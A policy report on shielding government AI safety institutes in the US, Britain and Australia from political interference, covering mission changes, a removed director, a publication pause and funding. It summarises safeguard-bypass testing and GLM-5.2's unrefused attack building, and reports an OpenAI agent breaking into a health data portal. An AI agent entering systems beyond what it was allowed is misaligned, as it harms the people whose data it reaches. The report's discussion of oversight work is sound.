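# Keeping publicly funded AI safety bodies independent of political interference

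## Political interference and the bodies exposed to it

A public evaluation body is a government-funded organisation whose job is to test or assess something and report what it finds. Such bodies assess whether a medical treatment works, which research proposals deserve a grant and, since 2023, what an advanced AI model can do. The politicians who control a body's funding may dislike its reports, and they often also control its name, its legal standing and the choice of its head. Political interference is the use of that control to distort or suppress the body's findings, or to punish the body for them.

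An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. The British one is now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In autumn 2026 the American one, a small unit of the Commerce Department, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, or "the US centre").

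### What a test result is for

A test usually begins when a developer gives the institute's staff access to a model, often before its public release. The staff give the model tasks related to a particular danger, such as breaking into a computer network or planning work with a pathogen, and try to get it to bypass its safeguards. They score the results, report them to the developer and the government, and may publish a version without the details that would help an attacker. The early British, American and Japanese institutes had no regulatory powers. IAPS's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a think tank's survey of the three, describes such evaluations as central to their work, alongside research, standards and cooperation between governments and industry.

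A finding has an effect only if someone acts on it. Developers can fix the flaws that testers find. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits UK AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. *Keep Australians safe*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists ministers, government agencies and existing regulators as the users of work by the country's new AI safety institute. The OECD has suggested that institutes could help governments decide which risks from a model are intolerable and contribute evidence to the international scientific report on AI safety.

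Almost none of these readers can repeat the test, because they lack the access, the staff or the secret details, so they have to take the tester's word. A hypothetical example shows how suspicion of interference makes a clean report less informative. Suppose one model in five is dangerous, and an honest test catches nine dangerous models in ten and never raises a false alarm. After a clean report, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 20% to about 2%. If readers believe that officials would turn half of all bad results into clean ones, the same report lowers their estimate only to about 12%. If they believe officials would change every bad result, their estimate stays at 20%.

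Even if the testers in this example are honest, readers' distrust does the damage. Withholding results causes similar harm. When a body publishes every result, readers know that silence about a model means it has no result. Once they think it may withhold bad news, they can't tell whether it has no result or a bad one. Pressure can also push a body to exaggerate risks, if a government has quarrelled with a company and would welcome a damning report. Readers then start to discount the body's warnings.

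This worry already extends to the US centre, where officials recently asked staff to report informally to the White House. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, critics feared that the centre's findings "could be altered or muted" in deference to the technology industry. When Australia's government announced its own institute, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) promised that working transparently would reinforce public confidence in AI and in the institutions that govern it.

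### Three kinds of interference

A government can go after a body's people, its work or its money.

- Partisan capture is control of a body's leadership or board by people chosen to serve a party or faction. Example: a new government fills every seat on a testing body's board with campaign donors.
- Content pressure is political pressure on what a body studies, funds, concludes or publishes. Example: a minister's adviser asks the testers to cut a paragraph on biological weapons from a finished report.
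- Defunding is cutting, withholding or ending a body's money in order to weaken, punish or close it. Example: a legislature halves the budget in the year after an unwelcome finding.

These forms of interference overlap in practice. A captured board can drop a line of research without an outside order, and threatening the budget is a common way to apply content pressure. The forms need separate names because the defences against them differ. For example, removal protection, a rule that the head can be dismissed only for neglect or misconduct, does not help a body whose funding has stopped.

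### Where legitimate control ends

Much political control of public bodies is proper. Elected governments may decide what a body is for and how much to spend on it in total. They may decide that an AI institute should focus on cyberattacks and leave bias in hiring software to someone else, or that the country does not need an institute at all. Such decisions can be bad without being interference.

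A working test for political interference is whether an instruction was general, public and issued before anyone knew the result, or specific, private and issued after. A published policy of omitting step-by-step instructions from reports on dangerous abilities passes, because it is general and public and binds the testers before they know what they will find. A phone call asking them to soften one company's report after the draft has circulated fails all three parts of the test.

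Real instructions often fall between the two. A minister may privately ask an institute to test a particular model at once because the intelligence services are worried about it. That request is specific and private, but nobody knows the result yet, and the minister isn't asking for a particular one. Timing should carry the most weight in such cases, because it is hard for a minister to rig a result that doesn't exist yet, except by forbidding the test.

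That exception matters because a government that strongly expects an unwelcome answer can forbid the question publicly and in general terms. People can also disagree about what a public change of mission means, as they have about UK AISI's change of name in February 2025. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on strains in AI governance, treats the change as a political rather than technical decision that narrowed the institute's scope to exclude the concerns of civil society groups. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes it as a broadening of the mandate. Ministers announced the change openly and it concerned the institute's whole field, so it looks like legitimate control by the test above, and the paper's objection is really to the merits of their decision.

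The test works best on content pressure. It is less useful for capture and defunding, because appointments are specific by nature and budget cuts are usually public. Those cases depend on the circumstances, such as whether the government gave a reason for dismissing the head, whether that reason is true, and whether comparable bodies also lost money or only the one that had just published something awkward.

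### The democratic case against insulation

There is a serious argument for keeping these bodies close to ministers. Voters can remove a government but not a laboratory director, so a director whom ministers cannot remove either may spend public money for years on a private idea of what matters. Deciding which dangers to test for first, or how much danger is acceptable, also requires value judgements, which technical experts have no special right to make.

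Independence from ministers also does not make an institute independent of companies. IAPS recorded the criticism that the first institutes' relationship with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality. An institute that depends on developers for access, and whose staff may hope to work for them later, could gradually adopt the industry's views, and ministers may be the only people able to correct this.

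Closeness can also bring influence. ABC News reported that some people argued that being closer to the president could bring the US centre more prominence and perhaps more money. And a unit inside a department is not necessarily servile. Dudley-Nicholson reported in *AI on a budget* that when senators questioned Australia's industry minister, Tim Ayres, about the institute in his department, he expressed full confidence in the department's capacity to give "frank and fearless advice". His answer reflects the traditional civil service view that officials tell ministers the truth in private and then carry out their decisions.

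This argument is mostly right, but it justifies political control only over the mission, the total budget and the decision about what to do with a finding. A minister who reads that a model is dangerous and allows its release anyway has made a democratic choice, but voters cannot judge that choice if the minister has had the finding rewritten first. Frank advice in private does not help them, because they never see it.

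### Legal form and real independence

Public evaluation bodies come in four main legal forms, and the form determines who has to agree before anyone can change or close the body.

Most AI safety institutes are units of a government department and have no separate legal existence. The minister or the department's head can rename, move or merge them by an administrative decision. When the Department of Industry, Science and Resources advertised for someone to run the Australian institute, it said that the institute is neither a regulator nor a statutory body and that the job is "not a statutory position".

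A law creates a statutory body and sets out its duties and powers, so changing them takes another law. The Australian Research Council, which funds university research, is a statutory body. The strength of this statutory footing depends on the law's wording, because the same law may let a minister choose the board or veto its decisions.

A chartered body, such as Arts Council England, holds a royal charter, which the British monarch grants on ministers' advice. The charter gives the body its own legal personality and governing council. Because ministers also advise on amendments, a charter protects better against a department's everyday instructions than against a government determined to rewrite it.

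A nonprofit corporation created by law is outside the government, and its employees are not civil servants. Congress chose this form for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which passed federal money to American radio and television stations. The president still picked its directors, and Congress approved its funding.

The last three forms can each support an arm's-length body, which the government funds but which makes its individual decisions without ministers. None of them guarantees that independence. The law, charter or founding memo sets out a body's independence on paper through its rules on appointments, dismissals, money and publication. Its independence in practice can be judged by whether heads serve out their terms, who sees drafts before publication, and whether reports that embarrass the government appear on time and unaltered.

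A body's formal independence may not match its independence in practice. The US centre is formally an independent division of its department, according to ABC News, but that status did not prevent the request that it report to the White House. UK AISI has little formal independence but has done well in practice. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting AI systems that escape human control, finds that UK AISI has won access to unreleased models that no other independent body has achieved, but notes that the influence of such institutes depends on political backing and industry cooperation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* concludes that UK AISI has no basis in legislation and that nothing would replace it if it lost political support. Its published testing software would survive but would carry no authority to act on findings.

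A claim of independence also needs to say whom the body is independent of. *Keep Australians safe* promises regulators independent advice from the Australian institute. That advice can be independent of the companies being tested, but the institute is a unit inside a minister's department and is not legally separate from the minister.

The table covers six AI bodies outside Britain and the United States. Entries marked "probably" are inferred from the body's location. The locations for Japan, South Korea and Singapore are the ones their governments chose in 2024.

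| Body | Where it sits | Who appoints its head |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Inside the European Commission, the EU's executive | The Commission |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Inside the federal innovation department | Probably the department |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency | Probably the agency |
| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | Inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory | Probably the laboratory |
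| Singapore AI Safety Institute | At Nanyang Technological University's Digital Trust Centre | Probably the university |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Inside the federal industry department | The government, as a senior public service post |

Every one of these bodies is part of a larger organisation. The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* contrasts Britain and the United States, which built new institutions, with the EU and Singapore, which gave the task to existing ones. A host can shield a small unit, because a minister who wants to pressure testers at a university has to go through the university. But the unit then also answers to the host, which has its own budget to protect. The EU AI Office helps to enforce the EU's AI Act, so it has legal powers that the early institutes lacked.

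Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, describes how Canada splits the work between a departmental office that leads on policy, government-directed projects with the National Research Council, and a researcher-led stream that the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research manages under an agreement. The researcher-led stream is the arrangement in the table most like an arts or research council. In Australia, the government appointed Kate Conroy, an air force AI specialist, to run the institute, and Dudley-Nicholson reports that Senator David Pocock asked why the government had made no public announcement. Nothing suggests that the choice was partisan, but a government need not explain how it filled the post if no law sets out the process.

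### Why an AI body is easier to lean on than an arts council

An AI institute has to ask companies for the models it examines, and in most countries they can refuse, whereas artists bring their work to an arts council because they want funding. UK AISI has no legal power to compel a developer to share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe a 17-day interruption to its access in autumn 2026, after the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from it. A government, even a foreign one, can therefore weaken a testing body by asking companies to keep models from it, without interfering with its board, reports or budget. Australia's AI Safety Institute also relies on developers' goodwill, working with leading companies under memorandums of understanding, and Canada's has a similar arrangement with the Canadian company Cohere.

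Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government announced a regulator in November, after an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal. The regulator would have power to penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models. Australia's AI safety institute would carry out the checks, still from inside the industry department. If the plan becomes law, the institute's findings could cost companies money, and both companies and ministers would have more reason to care about them.

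The second weakness is that AI institutes are small and the people who can do the work have better-paid offers elsewhere. The US centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Australia gave its institute A$29.9 million over four years, with A$3.5 million for the financial year in which senators raised the matter. Even UK AISI pays less than private companies. These engineers are harder to replace than an arts council's grant assessors, and a testing body that loses a dozen of them may lose the ability to run a whole class of tests. A government can therefore do lasting harm just by making the institute an unpleasant place to work.

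Third, secrecy exposes AI institutes to political interference. An arts council's decisions become public when it pays the grants. An AI institute may find that a model can help someone attack a power grid, and there are sound reasons to classify that finding, but a government can use the same reasons to hide an embarrassing one. In the Australian case, a mild example, the government published 18 recommendations from its review of the OpenAI breach and withheld the full report, apparently on national security grounds. The defence minister, Richard Marles, then told the public that the report "makes clear that we have really good cybersecurity protections". That may be true, but the public cannot check it. Although government agencies wrote that review, not the AI institute, the public would be in the same position if a minister gave a favourable summary of a classified model test.

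### How far the cases can be trusted

AI institutes have existed only since late 2023, which is too short a time to tell which protections last. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from older bodies in the arts, broadcasting, science and medicine, nearly all of them American, British or Australian. This report includes those bodies and the two AI institutes because they ran into political trouble, so they can't be used to estimate how often such trouble occurs.

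Recorded cases of political interference cannot show how often a safeguard works. Suppose twenty councils have staggered terms, meaning board terms that end in different years so that no government can replace everyone at once, and a government captures one council anyway. That council makes the news, and anyone who studied it alone would conclude that staggered terms do not work. The record can also make safeguards look more effective than they are. When a director quietly drops an awkward project before anybody asks, there is no vote or leaked letter to find, so the recorded cases lean towards bodies that resisted or officials who were clumsy. A case can still show how a government tried to interfere, what stood in its way, and whether that held.

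## The US centre that tests AI models

The Commerce Department set up the US centre in November 2023, at President Joe Biden's direction, as the AI Safety Institute. The centre is a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the department that works on measurement and technical standards, and AI companies deal with it voluntarily. Congress has never passed a law establishing the centre, so a commerce secretary can change its name, tasks or director without a vote in Congress. President Donald Trump's administration has changed all three since January 2025.

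### New names and new instructions

The institute's trouble began with the government-wide staff cuts of early 2025. In February, Fortune (2025) covered reported firings there, when neither the institute nor NIST had a permanent head. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran an advocacy group for AI regulation, warned against "thoughtlessly crippling the only office protecting us against catastrophe". He also described the danger as an unintended consequence of broad budget cuts, which seems right. Agencies across the government were losing staff, so the cuts don't appear to have targeted the testers.

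In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent new instructions to the outside scientists who work with the institute. NIST no longer asked them for skills in AI safety, responsible AI or fairness, and now wanted help reducing "ideological bias" in models.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Much of the work survived the change. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", his colleague MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The centre got its third name, CAISSI, in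 autumn 2026 because Trump had ordered the whole executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House instructed NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. It also instructed the centre to test Chinese models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", and to publish the results "as appropriate". Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, quotes that instruction in a letter to Lutnick.

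The government made most of these choices openly and before anyone had run the tests in question, so they count as legitimate control of the centre's mission, even though people may dislike them. The words "as appropriate" are a weak point, because they let officials decide whether to publish a result after they have seen it. Another weak point is in the centre's current official description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which gives the centre the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". That task gives the centre a reason to prefer favourable results for American models.

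### A director for four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre, and replaced him within days. Accounts of the decision differ. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the White House intervened to remove Burns four days into the job, partly out of antipathy toward Anthropic. Mitchell wrote in the conservative Daily Signal that Burns was still onboarding when the Commerce Department picked someone else. A department official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and gave no reason beyond a wish to move in a different direction.

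The hostility towards Anthropic is well documented. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had declared it a supply chain risk to national security. But only press reports link that dispute to Burns's removal, and no official has confirmed the connection.

One reasonable objection to Burns was that a director who had recently left Anthropic would have been judging former colleagues' models, and a rival company might reasonably have complained. The usual remedy is to keep such a director out of decisions about the former employer. The department did not cite a conflict of interest.

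If the press reports are right, this is the event of 2026 that comes closest to partisan capture, though it fits that term only loosely. The replacement, Chris Fall, was a science administrator rather than a party operative. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. The White House seems to have ruled out anyone from a company it was fighting, which could lead other candidates to avoid working for such companies.

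### The missing announcement

On May 5 the centre announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test their models before release. The announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, also included facts that the public had little other way to learn. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see what the models could do.

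Within a week the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters on May 11, in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, that the address showed an error message and later redirected to the centre's own site. Neither the department nor the White House answered questions about the removal. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* adds that someone told the centre's staff to take the page down without saying why.

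Anyone could check that the page was missing, so the evidence for its removal doesn't depend on an anonymous source. Who ordered the removal, and why, remains unknown. The removal was a mild form of content pressure, since the page held no test results and there is no report that the agreements lapsed.

The most likely background is a dispute inside the administration over who should test AI models. People involved called it a "knife fight", The Next Web reports. National security officials were alarmed by Anthropic's Mythos, a model that had found more than 10,000 previously unknown software flaws, and wanted intelligence agencies to examine such models before release. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, proposed a large evaluation centre under the director of national intelligence. Commerce officials objected that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily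 if intelligence agencies ran the tests, and that other countries would regard the tests as a weapon. A third group of aides wanted as little testing as possible.

### The order to stop publishing

That fight weakened the centre's position. On May 21 Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order whose draft, according to The Next Web, would have given the centre a formal mandate. On June 2 he signed a different order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which does not name the centre. It requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough for special treatment. The three agencies must consult several officials, including NIST's director.

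A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. The Journal named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, among the officials who gave the instruction. The reason was concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre was to keep testing and share its results within the government. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, notes that the Journal cited multiple unnamed people familiar with the matter. A White House spokeswoman, asked about the story, spoke of a "whole-of-government effort".

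The instruction was content pressure aimed at publication. It applied to the centre's public reports as a class, but the public learned of it only through a leak, and the centre already had dozens of results when it received the instruction.

The security reason still deserves weight, because attackers can use a detailed report on what models can do to choose which model to steal and which safeguards to attack. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, accepted much of this in a letter of June 26 to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director. Budd praised the NSA's expertise and asked that the centre be allowed to work alongside it. He also asked that the centre be allowed to publish its research "to the extent possible", arguing that outside researchers and companies build on it and that the centre's public reports on Chinese models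 had helped American businesses avoid unsafe ones. His letter shows that concern about the order extended to the president's own party.

The security reason for the pause in publishing has become less convincing over time. The pause was tied to putting the June 2 order into effect, and Trump had given the agencies 60 days to design the testing arrangements. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalised the voluntary framework in August but did not release it. In November, ABC News still described the centre as having stopped publishing.

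The framework has stayed secret despite several attempts to obtain it. In early August, a group of Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked the White House to explain how it assesses advanced models, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office still declined to hand over key documents after the agreement.

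### Chinese models were an exception

The centre published assessments of Chinese models after June. It finished *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) on July 8, a month after the reported order, and NIST released a public summary, *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on July 17. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. Later that month the centre and UK AISI published a joint preliminary assessment of another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. Khanna's letter quotes the two bodies as finding that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. ABC News' statement that the centre has stopped publishing its research therefore needs qualifying for the summer.

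The GLM-5.2 assessment is substantial, at 21 pages. In one test, the centre gave models 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser and scored how far each model got towards a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, against 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks of this kind that tested safeguards. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

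These details fit badly with the security reason for the June order. The centre published a hacking score for Mythos Preview, one of the models whose abilities had caused the alarm. It also reported that a freely downloadable model will help build attacks without refusing, and that model's developer cannot recall copies already downloaded. If the aim were to keep useful facts from attackers, a report on a closed American model would be safer to publish, because its maker can fix the weakness before publication.

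A more innocent explanation is confidentiality. The centre downloaded GLM-5.2 itself and had no obligations to Z.ai, whereas American developers set conditions when they hand over unreleased models, and the June 2 order provides for nondisclosure requirements. Confidentiality would justify delaying or trimming reports on American models, but it is a weaker reason for publishing nothing, since the centre can remove a developer's confidential details from a report and keep the finding.

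Selective publication can mislead even if every report is accurate. Suppose the centre tests ten American and ten Chinese models, finds a serious flaw in four of each, and publishes only the Chinese results. Readers would reasonably conclude that American models are safer. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, American models appear only for comparison, and mostly as stronger and better guarded, which they may well be. But according to Transformer, the companies' own documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the US centre. An American reader who wants government findings about American models therefore has to rely on what a British institute told the companies.

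Khanna cites reports that the centre no longer publishes results on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, and the GLM-5.2 assessment has no section on either. The administration had asked for those tests a year earlier. A wish to shield American industry does not easily explain the omission. Khanna asked Lutnick to justify it and to commit to testing future models. Readers can't tell whether the centre dropped the tests or ran them and withheld the results.

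### Sidelined over Mythos and Fable

In the second week of June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and they went offline. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) calls the measure a chaotic ban on foreigners' use of Claude Fable 5. A government testing body exists to inform decisions like this one, and the centre is part of the department that made it.

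Transformer reports that the centre was only peripherally involved. Fall received a briefing on the model's abilities, and the centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but the results had little influence. The contest was among people with influence over the president, including the former AI adviser David Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. The centre also played only a minor role when the government delayed and then approved GPT-5.6.

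Reports from the time contain little about test results. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributes the shutdown largely to personality clashes and quotes a White House official who blamed Anthropic's poor communication and said "our hands were tied". In Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Cairncross complains that the Treasury has become too involved, while Bessent's allies complain that Cairncross has not acted urgently enough.

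The government was entitled to overrule its testers. But the centre published no evaluation of Fable, so voters couldn't tell whether the government had followed the evidence, gone against it or never looked at it.

The episode is also the best argument for moving the centre closer to the White House. Independence is of little use to a body that can be right about a model and still have no effect on the decision. UK AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, which suggests that a body can have access to power and still test models well. Unlike the US centre's findings, however, the British institute's continue to reach the public, though only through the companies' documents.

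### An empty chair and a move to the White House

Fall resigned in July, three months after taking the job. Axios' *Scoop* reports that the Commerce Department confirmed the departure on the record. The reason is less certain. A department official said the appointment had always been temporary, but in April a spokesman had introduced Fall as "the next Director" in a statement that mentioned no time limit. Khanna's letter states both that Fall resigned and that the White House ousted him. Axios reported only a resignation, and on that evidence it would be wrong to count Fall's departure as political interference.

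Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who had been NIST's director for three weeks, also became the centre's acting director. The department expected to announce a permanent director in the coming weeks, but nearly sixteen weeks later ABC News found that the centre still didn't have one. Governments often fill posts slowly, and nothing shows that this vacancy is deliberate. Still, it leaves the centre without a full-time head who could refuse an improper request.

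On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a story from The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes its AI decisions. A senior Commerce official added that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. If that is right, the invitation dates from about April, the month Burns lost the job, and it would explain why Cairncross was giving the centre instructions in June.

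The Associated Press said in November that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which may well be the same arrangement. The change is fairly credible because people on both sides of the argument describe much the same thing. The Associated Press relied on two unnamed former officials who knew of the continuing conversations and feared repercussions for current staff. Former officials may have grievances, and they know the present situation at second hand, but The Information's main source was a White House official defending the plan. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions.

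The harm so far is only potential, and neither report includes a case of someone in the White House altering a finding. But the new reporting line creates an opportunity to press for changes, since officials who are negotiating with AI companies could see a draft before anyone else does. Because the arrangement is informal, it also leaves few records for Congress or a court to examine later. A written arrangement, with a rule on who may see drafts and when, would give the White House the same coordination and damage trust less.

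### Money and staff

ABC News reports that UK AISI's budget is eight times the centre's, while Transformer says it is almost six times. The ratios differ because of how each outlet treats a loan. Congress voted the centre $10 million, and the centre also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. Transformer includes half of the loan, which brings the year's budget to about $15 million, while ABC News counts only the money from Congress.

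Eight times $10 million is $80 million, and six times $15 million is $90 million, so the two ratios imply roughly the same British budget. The lower American figure better shows how secure the centre is, because the loan runs out and Congress has not promised to replace it.

UK AISI also has more than three times the centre's staff, but Transformer reports that many people consider the American team some of the best technical talent in Washington. The centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. Nobody has reported a budget cut that followed an unwelcome finding, so defunding is the only one of the three kinds of interference for which there is no evidence from 2026. The centre's lack of money has still made it easier to ignore.

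### What the bills would change

The most modest proposal is the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in the last week of June. It would write the centre and its existing work into law and raise the centre's funding to $20 million. Lawmakers had tried for much more, but a procedural rule capped the amount. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST and give it more powers. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to another department, such as Energy or State, because the Commerce Department's mission is economic growth and a poor test result can hurt business.

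A law of this kind would make it harder for a hostile government to close the centre or give its work to someone else, but it would have done little to prevent the events of 2026. Transformer's account of the bill includes no rules on who appoints the director, the grounds for dismissal, or when the centre must publish. Without such rules, the administration could still have replaced Burns, taken down the May announcement, stopped the reports and moved three officials to the White House.

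Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's draft Great American AI Act goes further on money and status. It would authorise $100 million for the centre, more than UK AISI receives, though Congress would still have to approve the money separately. The centre would leave NIST, stay in the Commerce Department, and license private auditors of AI models. Companies would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's advice. This would be a real gain, because independent auditors could have kept some testing going outside the government while the centre was silent. As Transformer describes it, the draft protects the centre's director and reports no better than the smaller bill does. Most Democrats objected to how broadly it would override state laws, and its sponsors have been trying to pass it in pieces.

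*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three later proposals that are mainly about power over companies. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December.

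- The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Its regulator would have had a legal basis for acting on Mythos and Fable, but a weaker measure to judge them by.
- Under the MONITOR Act a company would need approval before it released an advanced model. The government would then have had to decide on Fable before the release, through a process set out in law, and the scramble of June would have been less likely.
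- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, so that their access would no longer depend on goodwill. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, too late for any of this year's events even if Congress had passed it in January.

A regulator inside the Commerce Department would still answer to the commerce secretary unless the law provided otherwise. Legal protection against removal might have kept a director in office after a quarrel with the White House, to the extent the Supreme Court allows such protection. It might not have protected Burns, who had not yet started, according to the department. To protect someone in that position, Congress would have to regulate the appointment itself, for example by requiring a public selection process or a Senate vote. The June order would be easier to prevent, at least in theory. A law requiring the centre to publish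 a summary of every completed evaluation by a fixed date, with narrow exceptions for security, would have made a private instruction to stop publishing unlawful.

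## The UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI has no more basis in law than the US centre, but it has several times the budget and staff and, for most of its existence, has had better access to models. The main reason is that three prime ministers in a row have wanted it to succeed. Their support has continued through a change of governing party and provides most of the institute's protection.

### A start in Downing Street

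In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 10 Downing Street. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to that meeting and reports Sunak's recollection that the pace of progress had surprised even his guests. That spring the government set up a £100 million taskforce on advanced models, chaired by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. In November, Sunak announced at a summit at Bletchley Park that Britain would have a permanent institute.

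The institute became a directorate, or internal division, of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Sunak had created earlier that year. Setting up a directorate takes a ministerial decision and some money, so the institute could start work at once.

The institute now has "over a hundred exceptional technical experts", according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, an October speech by Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI (Narayan, 2026). The American comparisons of the two bodies imply a budget of $80 million to $90 million a year. That budget may grow. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) mentions another £500 million from the latest Budget, but that sum also has to pay for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, and the announcement does not give the institute's share.

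The institute's influence abroad has grown along with it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with similar bodies, often set up with British help, and several of those bodies use UK AISI's testing software, Inspect. After the institute showed in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, then technology secretary Liz Kendall said many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work, as Reuters reported in *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

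### Access by agreement

Developers let UK AISI test their models voluntarily. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was among the few bodies able to examine Mythos and Fable before their launch, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Companies benefit because skilled testers find flaws before criminals do. The institute's limited legal powers have probably helped, since a company will more readily hand over an unreleased model to a body that cannot fine it or block the launch.

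The arrangement failed in September. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the report with the prime minister in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Politico then reported the White House request that led to the 17-day interruption. On October 12 the government announced that testing of the newest models was under way, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The wording suggests that governments had to negotiate to restore access, which a laboratory director could hardly have done alone.

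### The promised law

Labour came to power in July 2024 with a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Ritchie quotes this promise in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* and argues that it is time to keep it. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the planned legislation would also turn the institute into an arm's-length body.

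Ministers later became vaguer about whether the institute would get statutory powers. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the government planned to grant them, the junior minister Feryal Clark replied in *AI Security Institute* (Clark, 2025) that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use. She did not answer yes or no, or mention the institute. That October, a peer asked about giving the institute binding regulatory functions. The reply, also titled *AI Security Institute* (Lloyd, 2025), began with optimism about AI and a description of the institute's research.

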